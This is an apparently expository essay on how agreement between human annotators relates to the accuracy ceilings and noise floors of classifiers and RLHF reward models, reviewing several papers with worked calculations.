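*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) avoided the problem of scales by simulating the annotators and using the same measure throughout. Each item in the first experiment was a single number $x$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. Two annotators independently labelled it positive with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$, so labels for items near zero were almost random. Each annotator labelled half of the 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. A logistic regression trained on the combined labels predicted the test labels.

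Over 100 repetitions, the annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.16, and the model's average kappa with the annotators was 0.35. The corresponding F1 scores were 0.58 and 0.67.

These results are close to what the theory predicts. Averaging over the normal distribution gives a pairwise agreement of 58.7% and an accuracy ceiling of 67.5%, which correspond to kappas of 0.17 and 0.35. The model had therefore more or less reached the real ceiling. Someone who knew only the pairwise agreement could have placed that ceiling anywhere from 59% to 71%.

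The second experiment made the task harder for the model. Richie and colleagues varied how consistent the annotators were, gave them opposite leanings towards the positive label, and let a second variable hidden from the model influence their answers. In half of the simulations, the model also sampled its answers from its predicted probabilities. They ran 400 simulations for each of 54 combinations of settings, and the model's average F1 was higher than the annotators' in more than 80% of the combinations.

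When the model always gave its most probable answer, it agreed with the annotators less than they agreed with each other in only one of 27 cases. In that case, the annotators were highly consistent, shared the same leaning and relied on the hidden variable as much as the experiment allowed. Larger differences between the annotators increased the model's lead, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each of them than they were to each other. The model also had the higher agreement under settings that Richie and colleagues consider realistic, where the annotators differed slightly, their kappa was 0.61 and the hidden variable had a small influence.

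The claim that agreement caps accuracy lasted because, for decades, most models were too weak to reach the level of human agreement, so nothing contradicted it. Models also do better where people agree more, which could easily look like a limit. Richie and colleagues point to a harm the claim caused. A 2015 paper justified a new word-similarity dataset partly by saying that models had reached the agreement ceiling on the older ones. If agreement was not the ceiling, the older datasets still had some use. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) make a similar assumption in *TASTE*, a dataset of designers' preferences, where they treat a single designer's accuracy of 0.741 as the ceiling for a model that scored 0.611.

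### Accuracy against true labels that nobody has

All the ceilings so far apply to accuracy against human labels. A developer may care more about accuracy against the correct answers, which nobody has recorded. Xu, Walder and Xu (2023), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, show that under two assumptions, agreement between annotators still gives some information about that accuracy.

The first result is an upper bound on how accurate people are. Whenever two annotators are both right, they agree. Assume that an annotator is at least as likely to be right when another annotator is right, which makes sense if some items are easier than others. Then the probability that both are right is at least the product of their accuracies, and for annotators of equal accuracy this gives

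$$(\text{average annotator accuracy})^2 \le \text{pairwise agreement}.$$

Annotators who agree 77% of the time are therefore right at most 88% of the time, on average. (The full theorem allows for unequal accuracies by counting each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves, which makes the bound looser for small panels.)

The second result is that a model's true accuracy is at least as high as its measured accuracy, under one assumption. On items where the annotators' combined label is wrong, the model must be at least as likely to give the true answer as to give any particular wrong answer. When these items are scored, matching the wrong label counts as correct and giving the true answer counts as an error. Under the assumption, the model gives the true answer at least as often as it matches the wrong label.

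If the lower bound on the model's accuracy is above the upper bound on people's accuracy, the model is more accurate than a randomly chosen annotator. Xu and colleagues applied this comparison to two public datasets, one on the sentiment of sentences and the other on whether one sentence follows from another.

| Task | Pairwise agreement | Limit on the average annotator's accuracy | Best model's measured accuracy | Confidence that the model is better |
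|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 2 labels | 88% | 93.9% | 97.1% | up to 62% |
| Sentiment, 5 labels | 44% | 66.0% | 59.1% | none |
| Inference, 3 labels | 77% | 87.9% | 91.9% | over 99.9% |

The confidence figures, from the 2021 version of the paper, account for sampling error in the test set but not for the possibility that an assumption is false. They are higher for inference largely because its test set has 10,000 items, compared with 1,821 for two-label sentiment.

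Xu and colleagues checked both assumptions on generated images, where ten crowdworkers named the most common colour or shape. On the colour task, annotators were right 83.6% of the time overall and 85.0% of the time when another annotator was right, as the first assumption requires. On the shape images that the majority got wrong, the stronger of two models was right 89.5% of the time and the weaker one 57.9%. These percentages could come from as few as 19 images.

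The second assumption is the main concern, because a model trained on people's labels may learn their shared mistakes, in which case it will be wrong on exactly the items where the majority is wrong. The models in this check instead learned from randomly generated images, apparently with the generator's own labels.

Suppose that 30% of items are misleading and each annotator gets them wrong 60% of the time, while annotators are right on 90% of the others. The average annotator is then right 75% of the time, and two annotators agree 73% of the time. A model that has learned to give the majority answer gets every misleading item wrong, so its true accuracy is 70%. But it matches the majority vote of a large panel on nearly every item, far above the 85% limit that the method puts on human accuracy. By this method, the model would count as superhuman even though it is less accurate than the average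 annotator. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of verified labels to test the assumptions, which seems essential with this kind of model.

### When annotators are not independent

The range for the ceiling assumes that labels are independent once the model's input is fixed. The simplest way to break this assumption is for one annotator to copy another. If annotators split 80–20 on every item, but the second copies the first one's label half the time, agreement rises from 68% to 84%. The formula gives a ceiling between 84% and 91%, although the true ceiling against a new, independent annotator is still 80%. Showing both annotators the same suggested label could have the same effect.

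The same problem arises, even without contact between annotators, when they have information that the model lacks. Suppose they listen to recordings but the model receives only transcripts. If a sarcastic tone determines the label, the annotators may agree every time while the model can't reliably predict the label from the transcript. Agreement of 100% then overstates this model's ceiling, and the remedy is to give it the audio. This is why Richie and colleagues' model could lose once a hidden variable influenced the annotators. Inoshita likewise defines the ceiling relative to the annotators, guidelines, context and set of labels.

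If annotators share a bias, such as all misreading the same policy clause, and the model's input includes what triggers it, the range still holds for the annotators' labels, though not for the intended target.

Lasting differences within a fixed pair of annotators can raise the ceiling above the formula's range. For example, a strict and a lenient moderator might agree on 80% of messages and always disagree on the other 20%. The formula gives a maximum of 88.7%. But a model that is right on all the clear messages also matches one of the two moderators on every borderline message, so its accuracy averaged over both moderators is 90%. If the model also knew which moderator would supply the label, it could score 100%. Drawing two annotators at random for each item from a large pool makes their labels exchangeable, which avoids the problem in the 90% case.

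A looser limit holds without any assumptions about the annotators. If two annotators agree on a fraction $a$ of the items they both labelled, a model's average agreement with the two on those items is at most $(1+a)/2$, because the model can match both where they agree but at most one where they disagree.

In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two graduate students rated 100 model responses on a five-point scale and gave identical ratings 56% of the time. An AI judge matched one student on 80% of responses and the other on 62%. The judge's average of 71% is well above the students' agreement with each other, but no set of ratings could have averaged more than 78%, because a rating can match only one student when the two disagree.

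## Can the noise floor be estimated from repeated labels?

Pairwise agreement reduces all the disagreement in a dataset to one number, so it leaves a wide range of possible ceilings. Several labels per item also show which items people disagree about, and that is enough to estimate the noise floor itself. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, proposed the most direct method. It takes the item-by-item formula for the noise floor under 0-1 loss and applies it to a sample of $n$ items. If $c_i$ is the probability that a new label for item $i$ is "violation", the estimate is

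$$\hat R^* = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(c_i,\, 1-c_i).$$

The formula needs no model and no inputs, so a hospital could share its doctors' confidence in each diagnosis without sharing any patient records. If the probabilities are exact and the items are a random sample, the estimate is unbiased, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ its error is at most $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(8n)}$. For 10,000 items and 95% confidence, this bound is about 0.7 percentage points. In tests on synthetic data, the estimate was fairly accurate with a few samples, while a neural network needed many more before its test error approached the floor. Putting the network's own probabilities into the formula usually underestimated the floor, because networks tend to be overconfident.

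Nobody knows $c_i$ in practice, so researchers replace it with a soft label, the share $u_i$ of annotators who chose "violation". Ishida and colleagues prove that this can still give an unbiased estimate if someone supplies the more probable label for each item. The estimate is then the average share of annotators who chose the other label, and one annotator per item is enough. But anyone who could supply the more probable label for every item would already have the best possible predictor.

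### A floor that no model should beat

The method was meant partly to detect test-set overfitting. A test error clearly below the noise floor suggests that the model was trained on the test items or that developers tuned it too closely to them.

Ishida and colleagues estimated the noise floor for CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which about 50 people labelled each of the 10,000 test images. They merged the ten categories into two in four different ways, such as animals against artefacts. A Vision Transformer had a lower test error than the estimated floor in all four cases.

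A difference in the labels is a better explanation than overfitting for why the model's error was below the noise floor estimated from CIFAR-10H. The original images came from web searches for each category's name, and people then removed the wrong ones. The CIFAR-10H annotators had to choose among ten categories after seeing only a 32×32-pixel version. They were less certain, so their labels had a higher noise floor than the original ones. The researchers first suspected overfitting because about 3% of the test images have duplicates or near-duplicates in the training set. The model's error rose slightly on a version of the test set without the duplicates, and more on a newly collected test set, but it stayed below the floor on both.

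When the researchers scored the model against labels drawn at random from the CIFAR-10H annotators, its error was at or slightly above the floor. They also collected repeated labels for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, where a ResNet-18 image classifier had an error of 3.85% against a floor of 3.48%.

These second comparisons could not have exposed overfitting. If the test label is drawn from the same annotators' labels that were used to compute the floor, any prediction has an expected error of at least $\min(u_i, 1-u_i)$ on that item, so even a model that had memorized all the annotations could not have an expected error below the floor. Checking for overfitting requires two separate sets of labels from the same labelling process.

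### With few annotators, the estimate is too low

If five raters choose at random between two labels on every item, the true noise floor is 50%. The average share of minority votes underestimates it, because five votes can't split evenly and are sometimes unanimous by chance. A 3–2 split has probability 20/32 and a minority share of 0.4, a 4–1 split has probability 10/32 and a minority share of 0.2, and a unanimous vote has a minority share of 0. The expected estimate is therefore about 31%.

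The estimate is too low on average for any number of annotators, because $\min(u, 1-u)$ peaks at an even split and random error in $u$ pulls it down. The size of the bias depends heavily on how close the item is to an even split:

| Labels per item | Expected estimate, even split (true floor 50%) | Expected estimate, 80–20 split (true floor 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 16.0% |
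| 5 | 31.3% | 18.6% |
| 10 | 37.7% | 19.9% |
| 50 | 44.4% | 20.0% |

Ishida and colleagues proved a limit on this bias, but it is very loose. For 10,000 items with 50 labels each, it allows the estimate to be 42 percentage points too low. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, derived a much tighter one. If an item's true probability is $\eta$ and it has $m$ labels, the expected shortfall is at most the smaller of

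$$\frac{\eta(1-\eta)}{m\,|2\eta-1|} \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2m}}.$$

The first expression shrinks in proportion to $1/m$ and applies to fairly clear items. For a 90–10 item with 50 labels, it is 0.2 percentage points. Near an even split it becomes very large, so the second expression, which shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{m}$, applies instead. The simulations matched this: ten times as many labels cut the bias by a factor of about eight with two overlapping classes and about three with pure coin flips.

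Since nobody knows $\eta$ for each item, they also derived a version of the bias limit that requires only an upper limit on the floor, such as the error of a good model. In their example, the Vision Transformer's 0.05% error on CIFAR-10 gives a maximum bias of 0.28 percentage points. This is far better than 42 but doesn't help here, because an estimate cannot be negative and so can be at most 0.05 points too low if the true floor is at most 0.05%. With 50 labels per item, the new limit improves on this trivial one only when the upper limit on the floor is above about 2.5%. The model's 0.05% error was also measured on the original labels, so it does not limit the higher floor of the CIFAR-10H labels.

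### With noisier annotators, it is too high

Collecting more labels does not help if the annotators are less certain than the process that made the test labels. More CIFAR-10H annotators, for example, would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong noise floor for CIFAR-10. Ushio and colleagues treat such soft labels as distorted versions of the true probabilities and try to correct them by calibration.

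A set of probabilities is calibrated if 70% of the items given a probability of 0.7 have the positive label, and likewise for every other value. Calibrated probabilities can still give the wrong noise floor. If half the items are certainly positive and half are certainly negative, the noise floor is zero, but a procedure that gives every item a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and puts the floor at 50%.

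Their remedy therefore also uses the order of the soft labels. It requires one ordinary label per item from the process that made the test labels, and has three steps:

1. Sort the items by soft label, from lowest to highest.
2. Replace the soft labels with the sequence of values that best fits the ordinary labels in squared error, under the condition that the values never decrease. Statisticians call this isotonic regression.
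3. Average $\min(c, 1-c)$ over the new values.

For example, five items might have soft labels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 and test labels of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third test labels are in the wrong order, so the procedure replaces both with their average. The calibrated values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, and the estimated floor drops from 26% to 20%.

Ushio and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true floor as the number of items $n$ grows, provided the distortion preserves the order of the true probabilities. Their upper bound on the estimate's error shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/3}$, so reducing the error tenfold can take a thousand times as many items.

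The order assumption may not hold. For example, shrinking photographs may make a clear image ambiguous while leaving a less clear one almost unchanged. In a large dataset, such failures raise the estimate, because the procedure then averages items with different true probabilities. If it assigns 0.5 to both an item that is certainly positive and one that is certainly negative, it attributes noise to two items that have none.

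On CIFAR-10, the noise floor estimated from the raw soft labels was far above the Vision Transformer's 0.05% error, and every calibration method tested lowered the estimate to a much more plausible level. The choice of method still matters, because on Fashion-MNIST a method that sorts items into 25 bins gave a floor well above a trained classifier's test error.

Because the true floor of a real dataset is unknown, Ushio and colleagues compared the methods by adding noise of a known size. Replacing a share $\rho$ of the labels with coin flips raises the floor from $R^*$ to $\rho/2 + (1-\rho)R^*$. If the original floor is 4%, replacing 20% of the labels raises it to 13.2%, and a good estimator's result should rise to match. Isotonic calibration and Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, were among the best methods on most of the six datasets. This test shows whether an estimator responds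 correctly to added noise, but does not confirm its estimate of the original floor.

Both teams also estimated a noise floor for peer review at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Ishida and colleagues calibrated each paper's average review score against the final decision and got floors between 6.8% and 9.6% for the years 2017 to 2023. Ushio and colleagues describe this quantity as the chance that an ideal reviewer rejects a good paper or accepts a bad one. But the calculation uses the committee's decisions as labels, so it measures how often the best guess from the average score alone would predict the decision wrongly. It can't show whether the decisions were right, and someone who also read the reviews might make fewer errors in predicting them.

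### Using one annotator as a check on the others

A held-out label can also correct the bias from having few annotators. For each item, an analyst can hold out one annotator's label, compute the soft label from the others, and calibrate the soft labels against the held-out ones. If everyone votes at random, the held-out label is positive about half the time whatever the others said, so the calibrated values are all close to 0.5 and the estimated floor is the correct 50%.

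With enough items, the calibrated estimate overstates the floor, because a handful of votes identifies an item's true probability only roughly. Suppose raters split 80–20 on every item, favoring one label on half the items and the other label on the rest. The raw shares from five raters give an expected estimate of 18.6%, and calibrating those shares against a sixth rater gives 23.5%. The true floor is 20%.

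Calibrating against the same annotations that produced the shares barely changes the estimated floor. Inoshita compared several methods on GoEmotions, a dataset of online comments that people labelled for 27 emotions or as neutral, with only 3.4 annotators per comment on average. When each emotion was treated as a separate yes-or-no question, the direct estimator and a simplified version of the isotonic one both gave an average floor of 2.74%. A statistical correction for the small number of annotators raised it to 3.69%.

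### Emotion labels and Fano's inequality

The problem is worse when annotators choose among many labels. Three people can't give more than three different answers, so the entropy of their labels is at most 1.58 bits. If seven emotions are equally likely, the true entropy is 2.81 bits.

One way to turn entropy into a minimum error is Fano's inequality. Suppose a model guesses the label and someone then wants to send a friend the true one. They can first say whether the guess was right, which takes $h(e)$ bits on average, where $e$ is the error rate and $h$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with that probability. If the guess was wrong, they must pick out one of the other $K-1$ labels, which takes at most $\log_2(K-1)$ bits. Together these must cover the label's entropy $H$:

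$$H \le h(e) + e\log_2(K-1).$$

With seven labels and an entropy of 1 bit, the error must be at least 15%. This is the most favourable case, in which one label has a probability of 85% and the other six share the rest. An item split evenly between two labels also has an entropy of 1 bit, but its minimum error is 50%. Fano's inequality therefore gives a valid lower bound that can be far too low, and the exact minimum, 1 minus the highest label probability, is better when the probabilities are known. (With only two labels, the two coincide.)

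Inoshita applies the bound to each item before averaging, which gives a stronger result. If half the items have no entropy and the other half have 1 bit each, the average of the item bounds is 7.5%. Applying the bound once to the average entropy of 0.5 bits gives 6.3%.

The main estimates use the exact minimum, with GoEmotions collapsed to seven classes. The estimated noise floor is 25.8% using raw label shares and 39.1% using NSB, a Bayesian method for estimating entropy from small samples. A typical public classifier had an error of 38.8%, which is 13 percentage points above the first estimate and about equal to the second.

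In a simulation with a known floor of 26.1% and three labels per item, the estimate from raw shares was 7.2 points too low and the NSB estimate was 6.4 points too high. A third method, which pools information across items, was within 0.3 points, but the simulated data came from the same family of distributions that it assumes.

Inoshita splits each comment's annotators into two groups to avoid the circularity that weakened the second CIFAR-10 comparison. He estimates the floor from the first group's labels and scores the classifier against the second group's. If the classifier beats the floor by more than sampling error, he follows a fixed rule and treats the result as a sign that the floor is too high, that test annotations leaked into training or that the two calculations used different kinds of label, never as superhuman performance. The classifier beat the highest floor estimates by 0.1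 to 1.3 points. NSB was too high in the simulation, so the most likely reason is an overestimated floor.

Splitting leaves each group with even fewer labels, which increases the downward bias. Inoshita's most cautious estimate also removes disagreement that a statistical model attributes to annotators' slips. This gives a floor of 15.0%, or 39% of the classifier's error. Across different settings, the share never fell below about 34%, and Inoshita concludes that at least about a third of the error is irreducible. This estimate is very conservative for a classifier scored against individual annotators, because their slips also make some of its predictions count as wrong.

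### Five designers and a ceiling of 0.741

The ceiling in the TASTE dataset has the small-panel bias in a less obvious form. Zhu and colleagues had five designers choose the better of two AI-generated designs, and took the share of votes for the winning design as the accuracy ceiling for each pair. The designers were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1% and split 3–2 on 46.6%. The average is

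$$0.173 \times 1 + 0.361 \times 0.8 + 0.466 \times 0.6 = 0.741.$$

If the designers had flipped coins, this formula would give a ceiling of 0.6875, although no model can predict a coin flip correctly more than half the time. The observed ceiling is only about 5 points higher. Zhu and colleagues also calculate a second ceiling of 0.767, which assumes perfect predictions on unanimous and 4–1 pairs and chance accuracy on the rest. Coin flips would again give 0.6875.

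The first ceiling is described as a single designer's accuracy against the majority of the other four, but the formula counts the designer's own vote. Leaving that vote out changes the accuracy on pairs that split 3–2. A designer on the winning side then faces a 2–2 tie among the others, and one on the losing side faces a 3–1 majority against them. If ties count as half, the average accuracy is 0.60 instead of 0.741, and designers who chose by coin flip would score 0.50, as they should.

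One way to predict a designer's vote is to take the majority vote of the other four, which puts the ceiling for predicting a fresh vote at about 60% or higher. Pairwise agreement in these data is 57.6%, so that ceiling is at most about 69.5% if votes are independent and the designers interchangeable. The published 74.1% is too high for this target. It may be too low for predicting the majority vote of all five, where the same data would allow a ceiling of up to 83%. In that case, the paper's warning that any accuracy above 78% probably reflects an error would be too strict.

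### Reliability of averaged ratings

Numerical ratings need a different calculation, because there is no majority label to match. A perfect model's correlation with averaged ratings can reach only the square root of their reliability. This limit follows from a formula in classical test theory:

$$r(\text{model, observed average}) = r(\text{model, true average}) \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}.$$

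*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* estimates this limit for 494 street images that people rated from 1 to 5 for how safe they would feel. The researchers randomly split each image's raters into two halves and correlated the two sets of averages. Over 2,000 random splits, the mean correlation was 0.356. Each half contains only half the raters, so the Spearman–Brown formula converts this to the reliability of the full panel:

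$$\frac{2 \times 0.356}{1 + 0.356} = 0.525.$$

The paper gives the square root as 0.737, but it is 0.725. By its estimates, the limit would be 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty.

The deployed model reached a correlation of 0.262. A second system, which had scored 44% higher on a benchmark, reached 0.250 on the same images. The reliability ceiling is nearly three times as high, so a limit in the ratings is unlikely to explain why two quite different systems scored about the same.

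In squared error, the noise floor is the unreliable 47.5% of the variance in the averages. The deployed model explains at most 6.9% of the variance ($0.262^2$), even with its scores optimally rescaled. The remaining 45.6% is approximation gap and training shortfall.

### Subtracting the floor from the test error

For any trained model, subtracting an estimated noise floor $\hat R^*$ from the true risk leaves three terms:

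$$R(\hat h) - \hat R^* = (R_H - R^*) + (R(\hat h) - R_H) + (R^* - \hat R^*).$$

The difference between a model's error and the estimated floor has three parts: the approximation gap, the training shortfall and the error in the estimated floor. If the floor is exact, the difference is an upper bound on the approximation gap, because the shortfall cannot be negative. On Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18's error is 3.85% and the estimated floor is 3.48%, so the gap would be at most about 0.4 percentage points. Some of that is probably shortfall, since Ishida and colleagues trained the network without data augmentation and did little tuning.

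With too few annotators, the estimated floor tends to be too low, so this bound is looser than necessary but still valid on average. With annotators who are noisier than the test labels, the estimated floor is too high and the bound can fail. On CIFAR-10, the subtraction gives a negative number, which is impossible for an approximation gap.

On GoEmotions, the upper bound on the gap is 23.8 points with Inoshita's most cautious floor, 13.0 with raw label shares, and slightly below zero with NSB. More annotators per comment would narrow that range but would not separate the remainder into approximation gap and training shortfall, because labels contain no information about what a particular class of models can represent.

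## What do agreement rates on preference labels say about reward models?

Developers of chat assistants mostly collect labels as comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, and the developer trains a reward model to predict these choices. The reward model then scores the assistant's responses during training, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

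A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, the reward $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, turns two rewards into a probability:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, the model predicts a 50% chance that an annotator chooses either one. If the rewards differ by 1, the response with the higher reward has a 73% chance of being chosen, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. Training minimizes the log loss of these probabilities on the annotators' choices. Most papers report accuracy, the share of comparisons where the chosen response has the higher reward.

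The formula gives each response one number, whoever is judging and whatever the alternative is. A larger network doesn't remove that restriction.

### Agreement of 73% and accuracy of 72%

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other on 72.6% (± 1.5) of comparisons. The reward model predicted these contractors' choices with 72.4% (± 0.4) accuracy.

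By the agreement bound, 72.6% agreement allows an accuracy ceiling anywhere from 72.6% to 83.6%. The reward model could therefore have been at its ceiling or up to 11 points below it. If it was 11 points below, two-fifths of its errors were avoidable.

In a second experiment, OpenAI split the labellers into five groups and tested reward models on the group left out of training. Accuracy fell to 69.6%, so a small part of what the models learned was specific to the labellers whose preferences they were trained on.

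An earlier OpenAI paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), narrows the range considerably. Its labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time when comparing summaries. Taking the most common of three labels raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

The size of that gain depends on how disagreement is spread across the pairs. If labellers chose at random on 56% of the pairs and all agreed on the rest, a vote among three labellers would not raise agreement. If they split 83–17 on every pair, the vote would raise agreement to 78%. The observed 77% is close to the second case.

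More exactly, let $d$ be the lead of the more common choice on a pair, as in the agreement bound. A majority of three agrees with a new judge at a rate of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{3\,\mathbb{E}[d^2] - \mathbb{E}[d^4]}{4}.$$

Agreement of 72% gives $\mathbb{E}[d^2] = 0.44$, and 77% then gives $\mathbb{E}[d^4] = 0.24$. By Hölder's inequality, $\mathbb{E}[d]$ is at least $0.44^{3/2}/0.24^{1/2} \approx 0.60$, so the ceiling is between about 80% and 83%. This estimate treats researchers and labellers as interchangeable, which is plausible because the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. It is also sensitive to sampling error. If the 77% had been 75%, the lower end would be 76%. If InstructGPT's comparisons were spread in a similar way, its reward model was probably closer to being ten points below its ceiling than to reaching it.

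*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a lower agreement rate, about 63%, between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. Even so, reward-model accuracy on the crowdworkers' choices rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of both dataset size and model size, across seven models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The smaller models therefore can't have been at the noise floor, and there was no clear sign that the largest one was.

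These rates also depend on which comparisons the researchers keep. Anthropic dropped every comparison where the crowdworker chose the weakest preference strength. Suppose the labels on a fifth of all comparisons are close to random and a model agrees with 70% of labels overall. Dropping that fifth raises its agreement rate to about 75% without changing the model. Anthropic also found that accuracy fell when both responses had high scores, so the 2022 figures may not apply to comparisons between today's much better responses.

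The accuracy ceiling also depends on the number of options. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people chose the best of four responses. The paper's authors agreed with each other about 60% of the time, which for four options puts the ceiling between 60% and 76%. They agreed with the hired labellers on only 38% of the sentiment comparisons and 46% of the summaries.

### Accuracy on recent human votes

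Recent reward models train on far more data, but their accuracy on open-ended prompts is often still in the low seventies percent. In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested two of them on votes from Arena, a website where people enter prompts and compare two models' answers. One is Arena's own 32-billion-parameter model, trained on more than five million human comparisons. The other is Skywork-Reward-V2, a public model with 8 billion parameters. They excluded ties from the test.

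| Prompts | Arena's model | Public model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other expert questions | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday requests | 74.2% | 59.6% |

Agreement is probably highest in mathematics because an answer can be clearly wrong, which leaves voters less to disagree about. The samples are small, and with 120 mathematics pairs the 95% interval is about 6 percentage points either way.

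Arena users normally vote on answers to their own prompts, so most pairs have a single vote and no agreement rate. We can still learn something about the noise floor by comparing the two models. On everyday requests, Arena's model is right 74.2% of the time, so about 15 points of the public model's 40% error can't be noise, give or take sampling error. Arena's model may be more accurate partly because it was trained on votes from the same kind of user.

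Accuracy is also an incomplete measure of a reward model, because it depends only on which of two responses gets the higher reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make RLHF extremely slow if it gives nearly equal rewards to all the responses the assistant is likely to produce.

### Preferences that no single score can fit

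Agreement rates can't reveal the approximation gap that comes from giving each response one number. Suppose that annotators fall into three equal groups, which rank three responses differently:

- The first group prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second group prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third group prefers C to A and A to B.

Two-thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. An unrestricted predictor can side with the majority on every pair and be right 66.7% of the time. A reward model has to put the three responses in order, and any order goes against at least one majority. Its accuracy is therefore at most

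$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{2}{3}+\frac{2}{3}+\frac{1}{3}\right) = \frac{5}{9} \approx 55.6\%.$$

The noise floor is 33.3% and the approximation gap is 11.1 points, so the reward model's accuracy is 55.6%. Two random annotators also agree on 55.6% of comparisons. A developer who believed that agreement caps accuracy would conclude that the model had reached the cap and attribute all of its error to noise.

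Suppose instead that two-thirds of annotators rank A over B over C, and the other third rank them in reverse. Every pair still splits two to one, so pairwise agreement and the noise floor are the same as before. But a single score can match 66.7% of the labels, so the approximation gap is zero. More labels per pair would distinguish the two populations only if the developer also checked whether the majorities form a cycle.

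In the cyclic case, a model trained with log loss would not reliably reach even 55.6% accuracy. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) builds on an earlier result that fitted Bradley–Terry rewards rank responses by their average win rate. Each response in the cycle beats one rival two-thirds of the time and loses to the other just as often, so all three average 50% and get equal rewards. The model therefore predicts 50% for every pair. Its accuracy is no better than chance, even though its log loss of 0.693 nats is less than 0.06 nats above the noise floor of 0.637.

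The fitted rewards also depend on which responses the developer sampled. If the developer adds a near-copy of A to the three responses, C usually beats the copy and B usually loses to it, so C's average win rate rises to 56% and B's falls to 44%. C now has the highest reward, although nobody's preferences have changed.

How much this matters depends on how often real preferences form cycles, and there seems to be little data on that. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) describes aggregated human judgments as "routinely intransitive" and cites work going back to 1954, but doesn't measure how often cycles occur. If 10% of comparisons belonged to cycles like the one above, the gap would be 1.1 points. Cycles that everyone shares would make the gap larger. If every annotator preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, agreement would be 100%, but a single score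 would get a third of the comparisons wrong.

Many preference test sets can't reveal cycles, because they have only one pair of responses per prompt and a cycle needs three responses. Some reward function therefore fits every majority choice in such a set, so limiting the model to one number per response adds no error on the test. The limit could still cause errors later, when RLHF uses the rewards to choose among many responses. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, but one person's ranking can't contain a cycle, so a cycle could appear only when rankings by different people are combined.

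Measuring cycles in majority preferences directly would require many votes on each of the three pairs among three responses. With too few votes, spurious cycles would appear. If annotators were evenly split on all three pairs, the majorities would form a cycle by chance one time in four.

### What a more general model gains and costs

A general preference model can represent cycles because it scores a pair of responses jointly. Formenti and colleagues use a version in which each response has a vector $z$ of 16 numbers with length 1:

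$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(\lambda\,\langle J z(x,y),\, z(x,y')\rangle\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry formula, and $\lambda$ is a learned scale. The fixed matrix $J$ flips the score's sign when the two responses swap places, so the two probabilities add up to 1.

With two numbers per response instead of 16, each response is a point on a circle, and $J$ can be a rotation by a quarter turn. A response then beats any other that is less than half a turn ahead of it. If A, B and C are a third of a turn apart, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.8 reproduces the two-to-one splits in the example above.

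This larger class reduces the approximation gap but can increase the training shortfall. Formenti and colleagues illustrate this with a case where the true preferences do follow a single score. They compare an estimator that learns every pair separately with one that learns a reward for each response, pooling all the comparisons that involve it. With $K$ responses, the upper bound on the first estimator's worst error is larger by a factor of order $\sqrt{K}$. For 100 responses and 100 annotations per pair, their formulas give 95% bounds of about 25 percentage points for the first estimator and 4 for the second.

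That comparison overstates the disadvantage of a real general preference model, which is a neural network and also shares information between pairs. The comparison doesn't show whether the extra flexibility is worth having, and neither do the paper's experiments, because their labels come from an AI model. That depends on how often people's preferences form cycles, which has not been measured.

### Why annotators choose different responses

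Much of the disagreement between annotators seems to come from differences in taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the individual labels behind two preference datasets, MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

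The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. The most common ones are below, and a pair can have more than one cause.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
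| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

These percentages are rough. The samples were small, and when three of the researchers classified the same 50 pairs from each dataset, their kappa was just under 0.6.

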